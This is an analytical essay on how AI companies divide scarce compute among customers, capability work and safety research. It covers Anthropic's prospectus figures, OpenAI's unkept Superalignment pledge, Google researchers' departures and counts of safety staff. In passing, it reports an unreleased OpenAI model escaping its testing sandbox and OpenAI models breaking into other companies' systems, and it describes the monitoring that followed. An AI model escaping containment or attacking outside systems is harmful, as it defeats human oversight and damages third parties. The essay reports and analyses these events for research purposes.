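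Some of the rise in mining injuries could therefore be a rise in reporting. Charles and colleagues checked for this by looking at severe injuries, which rose only a third as much as all injuries. But they counted any injury that kept a miner off work as severe. The Austrian study classed many such injuries as moderate and found that workers sometimes did not report them. The inspectors' findings do not have this problem because they do not depend on what miners choose to report.

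Booms may make some workplaces less safe even though the rate of fatal accidents stays steady. A boom gives firms more cash and also makes their output more valuable. If these effects roughly cancel out across the economy, the national death rate will hardly change, even if safety gets worse at firms with plenty of money and too little time.

### An AI company with cash but too few chips

An AI company that has plenty of cash but cannot get enough chips is more like a mine in a large group than like one of Cohn and Wardlaw's indebted firms. Rising demand makes each hour of chip time more valuable, just as a higher gold price makes an hour of digging more valuable. The extra revenue helps the company less than it would help an indebted firm, because money cannot buy chips that nobody is selling. The mining results therefore give some reason to expect safety work to lose compute, though a weaker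 one once the company can rent more chips.

Even during a shortage, extra cash can pay for salaries and outside testers, so a boom could give a safety team more people but less compute for its experiments. Spending on safety can also encourage faster production. Charles and colleagues show that if better equipment makes faster work less dangerous, a windfall may lead the owner to produce more, and accidents may not fall. Similarly, a better monitoring system could lead an AI company to release a model sooner.

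The size of the effect in mines is weak evidence of its size in AI. Charles and colleagues measured injuries and violations, but not how much time or money went into safety. A small rise in injuries could result from a large cut in safety work that achieved little or a small cut in work that was very effective.

Mine owners also bear more of the cost of poor safety than AI companies do. Inspectors fine them, and when accidents are common, insurers charge higher premiums and workers demand higher wages. Cohn and Wardlaw use the link between injuries and firms' market value to estimate that an injury costs the firm roughly $99,000, though they advise treating the figure with caution. If an AI company skips an experiment on deception, no injury appears in its records, and most of any later harm may fall on other people. In the mining model, the AI company has a lower κ, so it takes less care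 at any given price.

Another difference is that mine safety is a daily practice, while research into how future AI models might behave is an investment in knowledge. Injuries rose within a few months of a price rise, and prices from more than a year earlier had no visible effect, so a mine can recover quickly once the pressure eases. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is testing a model before release, because each day of delay costs revenue, as a stopped shift does at a mine. Methods that a research team has already developed remain useful during a shortage, but abandoning a project may leave developers without a method they need years later, when chips are plentiful again.

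## How AI companies divide scarce compute

Anthropic comes close to being a company with plenty of cash and too few chips. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and finances before it sells shares to the public. According to the newsletter thezvi, the prospectus shows that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company also told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute". Anthropic's accounts can be used to estimate how much of its compute serves customers, and a separate disclosure from September gives a figure for safety research.

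### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic reported its revenue, its total compute bill and the cost of serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the cost of free users and counted the rest as training, research and internal use, which includes employees running Claude for their own work. The percentages are shares of the total compute bill.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
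| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free users, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, while the cost of serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold and spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. Training, research and internal use took 71 percent of the extra $6.6 billion that Anthropic spent on compute, and paying customers took 21 percent. Because research's share rose, the surge of customers did not simply crowd it out, though the share might have risen further without the surge. The shortage probably also held down the cost of serving customers,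 since Anthropic could not serve everyone who was willing to pay.

Anthropic's paying customers brought in almost $7 of revenue for each dollar of compute they used. If the customers it turned away would have paid at the same rate, each dollar of compute spent on safety experiments had an opportunity cost of about $7. The true figure is probably lower, because a company tends to serve its most valuable customers first. Capability research had the same opportunity cost, and Anthropic still gave it most of its compute, so the company must have expected a large return from that research.

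Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It told investors that its supply "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", and that the short-term compute it buys to meet unexpectedly high demand usually costs more per unit. Its research teams and customers therefore share a nearly fixed supply within any half-year. Over several years, though, customers' money pays for more chips. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $266 billion six months later.

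### Safety's share of research compute

The accounts don't separate safety research from capability research. The best source for that split is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development. Within the research that AI systems themselves carried out, safety's share was about 12 percent, as Soni reported for Reuters.

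Some other news reports misread the second figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* took it to mean that AI-driven research used 12 percent of research compute. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to safety monitoring. But the figures are shares of research compute, not all compute, and monitoring is only one kind of safety work.

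The two figures also imply that AI-driven research used at most half of all research compute. If it had used half, its safety work alone would have taken 6 percent of the total (12 percent of a half), leaving none for safety research led by people. If it used a quarter, safety received 4 percent of the remaining research compute. One possible reason that this share is lower than the 12 percent in AI-driven research is that people still direct the largest training runs, which are mostly capability work.

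Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. The share would be higher under a broad definition of safety research. The rule still allows a project to count as safety research if it mainly serves safety but also makes models somewhat more capable.

Safety work can also receive a larger share of effort than of compute. Anthropic said that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that some safety research depends more on human expertise. The 6 percent figure therefore doesn't show what proportion of Anthropic's researchers work on safety.

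A single week may also be unusual. A company might use 100 units of research compute, including 40 for one large training run and 6 for safety. If the training run ends and its chips briefly sit idle, safety's share of the compute in use rises from 6 to 10 percent, although the safety team still uses only 6 units.

### About 4 percent of all compute

If training, research and internal use take about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, and safety research gets 6 percent of that share, then safety research gets about 4 percent of the company's total compute. That would be roughly $360 million for the first half of 2026.

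The estimate is rough, partly because the accounts cover January to June while the safety figure covers a week in July. The accounts also measure spending, and a dollar buys more computing power on some chips than on others. The "internal use" in the accounts may also include work unrelated to AI research. If such work made up a quarter of the category, safety's share of all compute would be 3 percent. If free users instead cost much less than Tom's Hardware allowed for, research would make up more of the total, and safety's share could be as high as 4.4 percent.

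Some protective work falls outside the estimate altogether. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way for AI companies to report their use of compute, and illustrate it with an invented company:

| Use of compute in the invented company | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% |
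| Classifiers that check customers' use for abuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

These numbers are not evidence about any real company, but two of the categories, classifiers and idle chips, have no separate line in Anthropic's figures. Anthropic probably counts the cost of classifiers as part of serving customers, so including it in safety spending could raise the company's safety share considerably. If Anthropic counts some of the cost of idle chips as research, less of that category is actual research, and safety's share is slightly lower than 4 percent.

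Dean and Larsen also define safety work more narrowly than Anthropic does. They count research as capability work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also improves safety. A company would therefore report a smaller safety share under their definition than under Anthropic's, and comparing companies would require a common definition.

### Capability research as the larger rival

By the same arithmetic, capability research gets about 62 percent of Anthropic's compute, and customers, including free users, get at most 34 percent. Capability research is therefore probably safety research's larger competitor for compute. Under the logarithmic version of the equal-value rule, with total compute fixed, safety's share falls from 4 to 3 percent if Anthropic doubles the weight it gives to customers, or to 2.5 percent if it instead doubles the weight it gives to capability research.

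There is also reason to think that capability research is becoming hungrier for compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research turns into better software:

progress ∝ L^0.55 · C^0.45

In this model, the progress gained from one more unit of compute is proportional to (L/C)^0.55, where L is research labour by people or AI systems and C is the compute available for experiments. If AI agents double research labour and compute stays the same, an extra unit of compute becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as useful. It returns to its earlier usefulness only when compute has doubled too. Tadepalli concludes that Anthropic has a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion to the help it gets from AI.

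The evaluation group METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the figure below half after accounting for the growth of research compute, though the exponents in his model are assumed. The same reasoning applies to safety experiments if agents help safety researchers as much. Safety's share of compute depends on whether agents raise the value of capability experiments to the company more than they raise the value of safety experiments.

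Some of the compute that serves customers could not easily go to safety research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for many of their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this used roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and notes that a developer may be unable to move that compute to research. Capability experiments, by contrast, often run on the same kind of chips as safety experiments and under the same management.

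Companies do capability research partly to win future customers. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that expected fewer customers in 2028 would presumably train smaller models in 2026. Training models to win future customers may therefore take more compute from safety research than serving today's requests does.

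Competition probably matters too. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its measurements to change if AI companies coordinated to slow development. This fits the race models, in which each company puts more into performance because its rivals do, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic was referring to all three measurements together and did not say how much the compute figures would change.

### What other companies disclose

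According to Business Today, Anthropic has suggested that other AI companies publish similar measurements but acknowledged that no standard method exists. Its own safety share appears to be the only one published so far. Outsiders know more about total compute. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, up from $6.8 billion in 2024. Such reports can be fairly accurate. The press put Anthropic's 2025 compute bill at $6.8 billion, and the company's prospectus later gave $7.3 billion.

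It is harder to find out how Google DeepMind and Meta divide their compute. Both get it from parent companies that also use AI chips for older work, such as choosing which ads to show. Epoch AI tries to exclude that work from its estimates but says the boundary is unclear, particularly at Google DeepMind, whose research may also support the older work.

Accounting differences also make the shares for OpenAI and Anthropic difficult to compare. When a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI did not pay for the compute and booked only 20 percent of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft may have used up to a quarter as much compute for this as OpenAI had in total. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute and used 40 for customers, counting another 25 units at Microsoft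 would raise its customer share from 40 percent to 52 percent (65 out of 125).

In February 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that long-term, foundational research accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). This is compatible with the two thirds at Anthropic. But Chen was answering current and former employees who said the company had moved resources away from experimental work, so he had a reason to define such research broadly, and he gave no figure for safety.

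OpenAI's most specific figure is that safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent of its compute that OpenAI promised to safety research in 2023. If monitoring adds 20 units of compute to every 100 units of the work it covers, it uses a sixth of the combined 120. Its share of the whole company's compute is smaller, because not all work needs monitoring. For example, if monitoring covers half of a company's other compute, it takes about 9 percent of the total. When chips are short, compute for monitoring has to be taken from other uses, which could include safety experiments.

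The monitoring followed a serious incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training and shifted resources towards safety. It paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

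OpenAI held back its largest capability project in a year when it was short of chips, which is evidence that safety doesn't always lose out when compute is scarce. However, it did so only after the danger had become visible, and it used the time to secure its own research systems.

### Products and projects that OpenAI cut

OpenAI also cut products. It freed chips by closing its video app, Sora. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* describes the closure as part of a wider campaign. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT before the company sold shares to the public.

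Researchers at OpenAI have to ask senior executives for computing credits before they can start a project. People close to the company told The Irish Times that executives often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or granted too little to test an idea. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. In December 2025, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT.

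The equal-value rule predicts cuts like these, even to a well-known product. The chips freed from Sora may have spared some research from cuts. But safety projects had to compete for credits at the same high shadow price, and a project unrelated to ChatGPT had little commercial value in its favour.

The campaign against side quests also affected safety staff. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, and gave senior staff in separate teams responsibility for risks such as biological and cyber attacks. This reorganisation doesn't show whether the work lost or gained compute.

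### Whether safety research has lost compute

A single measurement of safety's share of compute cannot show diversion, because the share may always have been low. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which will eventually allow comparisons over time. For now, its accounts let readers calculate how large safety's share must have been in the past for a loss to have occurred.

If safety research received 6 percent of Anthropic's research category throughout the first half of 2026, it got about $360 million. Anthropic spent about $1.2 billion on the whole category a year earlier, so spending on safety compute would have fallen only if safety's share in early 2025 had been more than 30 percent, five times its later share. That seems unlikely, even allowing for errors in the estimates and changes in what a dollar of compute buys.

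A fall in safety's share of Anthropic's total compute is much more plausible than a fall in the amount. The share fell if safety had more than about 8 percent of the research category in early 2025, which the accounts don't rule out. Evidence about the share would therefore be more useful to a critic who believes safety has lost ground at Anthropic, since the amount has probably grown.

The amount spent on compute for safety research will probably keep growing. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity, compared with about $18 billion a year at its early 2026 rate. Even if safety research then got only 1 percent of the $103 billion, it would have more money for compute than it has at 4 percent today.

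Whether that would be enough depends on how much safety research Anthropic needs, and that need is growing. In February 2026 Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research, and by August it led 26 percent. About 30,000 AI agents were then working on the company's main internal platform at any one time, Soni reports, and Anthropic screened every action before an agent could carry it out. Its systems also flag around 100,000 records of agents' work each week, according to IT之家, and pass about 50 of them to people. If agents take over more of the research, Anthropic will need more compute to check their work, in addition to the compute it needs for experiments on making the next model safer.

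## Research teams that were refused compute

A company can spend more on safety compute every year while one of its safety teams has too little, and its accounts would not show the shortage. Evidence about particular teams comes mostly from what researchers have told reporters about two companies. Members of a safety team at OpenAI said the company promised them a fifth of its compute but delivered a small fraction of that. At Google, researchers on ordinary AI projects say they lost chips to paying customers and to Gemini, the company's main AI model. Almost none of these Google researchers worked on safety, which makes their case a useful comparison.

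### What OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large amount of compute. It also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

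OpenAI worded its pledge in two ways in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In one, it dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the new team and its effort. In the other, it dedicated that compute over four years to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which it expected many teams to work on. Under the second wording, OpenAI could count other teams' work towards the 20 percent. Both versions covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, so the amount would not grow with the company.

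Nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent, according to a source quoted by Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The source described several possible readings. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023, they would have given the team roughly these amounts:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
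| 20 percent every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 percent every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Most of it in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

The last row is more plausible than it looks, since the plan was to build an automated researcher first and give it large amounts of compute later. But Leike, who wrote the announcement with Sutskever, seems to have expected a lot of compute. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted his comment at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

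### The refused requests

OpenAI allocated compute through a budget that it revised every quarter. Between revisions, researchers could ask for extra chips, called "flex" compute. About half a dozen people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that the team's budget never came close to 20 percent and that executives routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

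In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members. Leike's account carries more weight than the others because he gave it under his own name. He wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

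Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true if the team began with little compute and then lost its advocate.

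OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike that they needed to "keep elevating" their safety work, and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division. If their compute moved with them, ending the team may not have been a loss for safety research. OpenAI appears not to have published any figure showing whether it did.

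### One or two percent

In 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker reported that Superalignment had received between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, citing four people who worked on the team or closely with it. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes the passage at length. One researcher said that most of this compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

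The four people may overlap with Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be fully independent. The percentages also have different bases. The pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, while the 1 to 2 percent is a share of the company's growing compute while the team existed. If the total had doubled to 200 units, the team would have had 2 to 4 units. If it had quadrupled, the team would have had 4 to 8, which would satisfy the second and third rows of the table. Under the first row, OpenAI's compute would have had to grow tenfold in under a year for even 2 percent to equal the promised 20 units.

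OpenAI could therefore argue that it was still on course when it disbanded the team. But according to the same passage, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Her reply suggests she did not think the company was keeping its promise.

The promise was still useful to OpenAI. Leike told The New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". The announcement had also invited machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch fields, and plentiful compute is a good reason to accept. Some recruits may have given up other safety jobs, or other careers, to run experiments that they never got the compute for.

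Farrow and Marantz estimated that the promised 20 percent of compute could be worth more than a billion dollars. At that rate, 1 to 2 percent of the same total would be worth $50 million to $100 million, far more than most university groups could pay. According to Tech Brew's summary of the investigation, the reporters asked to speak to OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or similar disasters, and a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman said that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

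### What the Musk trial added

Sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, added little evidence about compute. Sutskever testified that Superalignment had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). That makes the refusals harder to excuse, though he was describing a team he had led.

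Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team, said the company shifted its focus from research toward products while she was there. When OpenAI's lawyers asked her about the need for massive amounts of compute, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She gave no figures for her own team or for Superalignment.

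Altman's testimony is more useful. According to Elizabeth Lopatto's live coverage, he said OpenAI realised in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, that it would need a lot more compute for both research and the models the public used. So the company was probably short of chips in the year it made the pledge. Altman had some interest in saying this, though. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he also defended OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money.

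KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk had sued over whether OpenAI abandoned its charitable mission and enriched insiders. A court could reject those claims whether the team got 2 percent of the compute or 20 percent, so the verdict doesn't settle how much it received.

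### Google's researchers

Google has run short of compute even though it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses. In 2026 its cloud division had more than $460 billion of contracted work still to deliver, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, said, "We are compute constrained in the near term." *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a Bloomberg story reprinted in the Los Angeles Times, describes how the shortage affected Google's researchers.

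In the summer of 2025 Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI laboratory, photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai wanted to build AI that understood images better, but concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, so he left and founded a company called Elorian to do it. He says that researchers at Google who want more compute now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini. He also says that in 2024 one large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work.

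Ioannis Antonoglou left the same year because he thought Google was putting too little compute into post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model they have already trained. They disagreed about how to build a better Gemini, so even work close to the main product could lose out on compute. Of these researchers, Tom McGrath comes closest to being a safety researcher. He is now chief scientist of Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models. He says that researchers who joined the big training run were rewarded with compute and promotion, and that those who didn't might get no chips at all. But he left in 2023, well before the shortage of 2025–26, so at least some of this pressure came from Google's race to catch up with ChatGPT.

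Noam Shazeer co-led the Gemini models (Quartz, 2026), and he left for OpenAI after Google cut compute for one of his teams. If someone in that position can lose chips to another project, a refusal is weak evidence that a company thinks little of the work. It is also unclear how much the cut contributed to his departure. In his public farewell, he thanked his colleagues and called the decision difficult. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes his move as part of a flurry between AI companies, which were competing harder for top researchers because many developers believed that AGI was near.

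Google says it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to its most important priorities, and that it balances customers' needs against long-term research. Pichai has said that leaders make sure its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has what it needs to build the most advanced models. These statements are consistent with the researchers' accounts, since most of them complain that Google favours those models over everything else. The process also seems less orderly than Google suggests. People familiar with it told the Wall Street Journal, for a story on the hunt for computing power that the Hindustan Times reprinted, that the co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it to help projects he thinks important. They also said that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research.

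Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, once rationed chips through an internal market. Each researcher received credits to spend, and prices rose and fell with demand. Researchers pooled their credits, and some used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday, so a few people who believed in an idea could test it without persuading an executive. Models were smaller then, and credits might not cover a serious experiment today, but the old market shows that the same company can ration chips by different rules and favour different research.

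### Shortage or priorities

When compute is short, leaders have to refuse some teams, but they choose which ones. The logarithmic version of the equal-value rule can separate the effect of the shortage from the effect of that choice. Suppose a company divides 100 units of compute among safety, exploratory research with no product in view, and everything that serves customers or improves its main model.

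| | Safety | Exploratory research | Customers and main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.0 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| Company doubles the weight on customers and main model | 2.7 | 5.4 | 91.9 |
| Company halves the weight on safety | 2.6 | 10.3 | 87.2 |

The safety team loses nearly half its compute in both cases, so it could not tell from its own budget which case it was in. The exploratory researchers could tell, because they lose just as heavily in the first case and gain slightly in the second. Google's researchers describe something like the first case. Their projects had nothing to do with safety and still went short of compute, which suggests that a shortage hurts any research without near-term returns. Safety research would suffer too, to the extent that it lacks such returns.

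The same comparison can't be made for OpenAI, because the reports on Superalignment do not cover how exploratory teams fared in 2023 and 2024. The Irish Times found that by 2026 OpenAI, like Google, was also refusing compute to researchers outside language models. Unlike those researchers, however, the Superalignment team worked on language models, and OpenAI had publicly promised it compute.

Several details suggest that priorities mattered at least as much as shortage in this case. OpenAI made the pledge after ChatGPT succeeded, when its leaders already had reason to expect a shortage, and a reserved share is only useful when chips are scarce. Most of Kahn's sources said that access worsened after Sutskever lost his influence, and that loss did not make chips scarcer. Keeping the pledge would also soon have taken a much smaller share of OpenAI's compute. If the company's compute quadrupled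 in both 2024 and 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, 20 percent of what it had in mid-2023 would have been little more than 1 percent of its total by the end of 2025. For comparison, safety research probably received about 4 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2026.

More charitably, Altman and Brockman may have believed that testing current models would prevent more harm than preparing for superintelligence, and so ranked one kind of safety work above another. Critics could still object that customers want tested models anyway, while there is no such demand for research on superintelligence.

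OpenAI's priorities then changed during a worse shortage. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the training pause in August 2026 was the first time the company had held back AI development over safety. OpenAI also tightened the security rules for computing environments that train and test its most capable models. Few environments met the new standard at first, which created a second shortage, of secure compute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. Work on customer products continued, so capability research seems to have been affected most.

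The change came partly because OpenAI's models had broken into other companies' systems in July. The company's own safety policy also committed it to pausing once a model reached a "critical" level of skill at cyber attacks, which a new model called Astra may have done. That threshold leaves less room for interpretation than a pledge of 20 percent of the compute secured to date. The risk of losing staff may also have mattered. Andrew Freedman, who heads the safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause, and several of the company's safety leaders had already gone, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

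If Freedman is right, the fear of losing staff helped produce both the 2023 pledge and the 2026 pause. Researchers whom other companies want can use that fear to get compute. Google offered Anna Goldie more when she was about to leave to start a company. She left anyway, raised $335 million with her co-founder, and says she found about as much compute outside Google as it had offered her. A safety researcher with nothing to sell usually can't raise money for chips this way, so her threat to leave is less effective unless another AI company wants to hire her.

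### Which cases reach reporters

Almost everyone who described these refusals had a grievance or an interest. Most of the named Google researchers now run start-ups, and the story that a rich company overlooked their idea would appeal to investors. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously. Some feared losing their jobs, and others feared losing their shares, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the equity of former staff who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the clause and that the company had never used it. People who take such risks probably have a real problem to report, but the clause may have deterred others from speaking, so the published complaints could also understate the problem.

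Satisfied teams rarely talk to reporters. If AI companies approved 90 requests for compute and refused 10, and nine of the refusals but only one of the approvals became public, readers would think that companies refuse almost every request. The real proportions are unknown, as is whether companies refuse safety teams more often than other teams asking for similar amounts. OpenAI and Google presumably keep some internal record of requests and decisions, from which both could be worked out. For now, even a generous offer tends to become public only when it fails, as Google's offer to Goldie did.

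## The people and money in AI safety research

Outsiders can count safety researchers more easily than refused requests for compute, because most researchers have public profiles. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy. Its estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 in technical research. The boom may have slowed this growth by raising pay elsewhere, or caused much of it by making the subject seem urgent.

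### Counting safety researchers

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese listed 70 organisations that did technical safety research, three of which had closed by 2025. He estimated each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and calls the final number "an intuitive guess". His estimates include 31 people at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, both of which test AI models.

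Readers found that McAleese had entered one organisation twice, and one thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members, not 30. Another noticed that the new version had raised the figures for past years too, and suggested that the true current total might be 50 to 100 percent higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. The method also leaves out company employees who work on safety only some of the time.

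McAleese estimates that technical staff grew by 21 percent a year. This is probably too low, because he assumed that every organisation had always been its current size. His method counts DeepMind as having 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010. If one group grew from 10 people to 30 between 2020 and 2025, and a new group hired 10, the true total would rise from 10 to 40, but his method would show a rise from 30 to 40. The doubling from 300 to 600 since 2022 implies growth of 26 percent a year, but part of that comes from organisations McAleese had missed earlier.

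### Growth at the AI companies

AI companies have grown much faster. One reader of McAleese's analysis noted that OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and guessed that capability research as a whole was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. If safety research grew by 25 percent a year and capability research by 35 percent, the number of safety researchers would triple in five years, but the ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers would fall by about a third.

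Total headcount exaggerates the gap because many new employees don't do research, and hiring them lowers safety's share of staff even if no researcher leaves safety work. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open positions, and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's.

The only broad count of safety staff inside the companies comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson, which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI would not give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people, or about 3.4 percent. It used a broad definition that included temporary fellows and outsiders who report bugs for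 a reward. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic still said the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures.

Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, but Anthropic said this figure "materially understates" the true number. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show whether Anthropic's safety staff grew, because nobody has published a comparable count for an earlier year. The same 119 people would have been 13 percent of Anthropic's employees at the end of 2024 and 2 percent in September 2026.

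### Safety's share of published research

Safety research has grown steeply at leading conferences. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten of these conferences by title and abstract. The study defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Such work grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The conferences also accepted about three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to about 1,290.

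That is a 37-fold increase in five years. At McAleese's growth rate, the number of technical safety researchers would have grown only 2.6-fold in that time. People outside the organisations he lists probably wrote most of the additional papers. Many may be academics and students who chose a subject that had become popular, and some may have started to call the kind of work they already did safety research. This is good evidence that the boom did not cause a net loss of safety researchers, though it can't show how many experienced people left.

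Silva found that 94 percent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, which is weak evidence about how much difficult work is being done. A shortage of staff or money would favour such tests because they are often cheaper than studies of people using AI systems, but machine-learning researchers also have a long habit of using them.

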